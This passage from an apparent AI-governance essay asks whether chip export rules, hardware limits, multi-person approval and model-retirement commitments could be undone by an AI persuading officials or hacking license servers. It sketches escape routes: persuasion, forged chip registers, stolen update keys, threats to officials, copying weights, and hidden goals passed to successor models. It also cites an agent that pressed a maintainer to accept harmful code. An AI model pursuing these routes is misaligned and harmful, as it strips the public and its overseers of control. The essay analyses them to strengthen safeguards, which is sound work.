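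Support from companies can shift too. In March 2025 OpenAI told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report from October 2026 that the company had stopped pushing for them. One lobbyist explained that there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". OpenAI also depends on Nvidia, which invested $30 billion in it in February. The silence was brief, if it was ever complete. *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* (Kasanmascheff) relays a Bloomberg report from November 12 that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

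Lobbying has also stopped controls before they began. In the summer of 2026, White House officials considered sanctions and a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open-weight models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and that the administration backed off for the time being.

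The GPT-4o protest and the changes in chip policy show that people can undo upstream controls quickly through ordinary politics, without even a new law. Neither shows a model acting on its own behalf, because users organized the protest, and officials and executives changed the chip rules for commercial, diplomatic and security reasons. The closest case is the AISI agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

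They are weaker evidence that an AI could do the same. Nvidia's influence comes partly from its money and from chips that other companies need, and an AI adviser might have neither. But an AI that favored looser rules would find many people already arguing for them, and its advice might be hard to distinguish from theirs.

Public opinion can also make controls stricter. Rhodium Group reports that Democratic leaders described their victory in the November 2026 elections partly as a rebuke to the technology lobby, amid a growing backlash against data centers. It still expects a "muddled path" for chip controls, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology advisers keep the government from committing fully in either direction.

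In a survey of eight experts for the research group FAR.AI, Levy, Yang and Pelrine found wide disagreement about where this kind of risk is greatest (*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, 2026).

### Rules built into hardware

A chip that stops working without a current license leaves less to the judgment of the people operating it. But people still have to require such chips, issue the licenses and control the software updates.

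Congress has moved slowly on even a modest hardware requirement. The Chip Security Act would require exporters, before shipping a chip abroad, to include a way to check its location. The House version dates from May 2025, but Senate leaders still had no final agreement in mid-November 2026 on adding the act to the annual defense bill, according to Kasanmascheff. Persuasion could therefore prevent a hardware rule from being adopted.

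If an update can loosen the limit on chips already in use, whoever approves updates can remove it from millions of chips at once. A limit that no update can loosen could stay in force even after a government changed its mind, but nobody could correct it either. For example, engineers couldn't lower a limit on training compute on chips they had already sold, however much algorithms improved.

### Decisions that need several people

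Suppose an AI has an independent one in ten chance of persuading each of five officials to lift a control. If any one official can lift it alone, the AI has a 41 percent chance of succeeding. If all five must agree, its chance falls to 1 in 100,000.

The advantage reverses when all five must agree to enforce the control, because the AI then needs only one of them to object. Its chance of blocking enforcement is 41 percent. A council that needs consensus both to stop a model and to restart it has this weakness. Shared keys avoid it by letting any member stop the model but requiring every member to restart it. However, one mistaken or hostile member could then stop a harmless model.

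The officials may not decide independently, either. They may belong to the same party, fear the same voters or consult the same AI. In the extreme case where all five always decide alike, the AI's chance of winning them all over is one in ten, and adding more officials doesn't reduce it.

Congress is considering a version of this safeguard. The AI OVERWATCH Act would set limits by statute on exports of the most advanced chips and give Congress more oversight of licenses, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The administration could not then repeal those limits by itself, but it could still enforce them weakly. For example, nobody enforced the AI Diffusion Rule for a year. Nvidia and AMD are lobbying against parts of the bill.

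Involving other countries would spread decisions about the controls across more governments. The proposed MATCH Act seeks matching restrictions from allies that supply chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan. If each country kept its own law, an AI that persuaded American officials to lift their restrictions would still have to persuade Dutch and Japanese officials. But where allies do too little, the draft bill would extend American restrictions instead, and that part of the controls would again depend on the US government.

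Shared authority can also be too slow. One bureau's letter was enough to get Claude Fable 5 taken offline, whereas a committee of several agencies or states might have debated for weeks. This is another reason to make stopping a model easier than restarting it.

### Commitments made in advance

A developer could promise to retire each model on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has found a problem with it. Nobody would first have to prove that the model was manipulating people, and its users would know from the start that they would lose it.

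The two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o offer a rough test. The first, in August 2025, came without notice and failed. The second went ahead in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. The notice probably helped, but most users had also moved to newer models by then. Naito recommends gradual rollouts, published retirement schedules and a short overlap between old and new models. An overlap would make the change easier for users, but it would also give a dangerous model more time with them.

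Retiring a model doesn't help much if its replacement has the same hidden goals. This could happen if the developer trains the new model on material from the old one, or designs it to keep the traits that users valued.

The people who make a commitment may also abandon it. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes how the Trump administration first removed requirements for safety reviews, then asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit its next model to users the government had approved. That change made policy stricter, but a later administration could reverse it just as easily. A promise made before a model exists is at least free of that model's influence when it is made, and breaking it in public would draw attention. A law or treaty would be harder to abandon than a company policy, but lawmakers can amend a law and states can leave a treaty.

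### Attacks on the systems that enforce controls

Cyberattacks and weapons could also undermine the controls themselves. A hacking model might break into the servers that issue chip licenses, falsify a register of chips or steal the keys that authorize updates. An AI with weapons might threaten the officials. The controls' dependence on human decisions is therefore a weakness whichever route an AI takes, even if persuasion is the most direct way to exploit it.

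A control usually takes longer to restore after successful persuasion than after a break-in. Officials still want the control to work after a break-in, so they can replace the keys, rebuild the register and look for the intruder. If they have been persuaded, the people with authority to restore the control no longer want to, and they may regard its removal as a sensible reform. Other people can still challenge them, but only through slower routes such as courts, elections or the press. A break-in can be worse if it has permanent effects, for example if the model uses it to copy its weights to machines that nobody can find.

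Hardware rules offer limited protection, because moving a decision from an official to a chip makes it less vulnerable to persuasion but more vulnerable to hacking. An AI good at both could use whichever is easier, unless loosening a control requires both a valid cryptographic key and the agreement of several people who do not all rely on the same AI.
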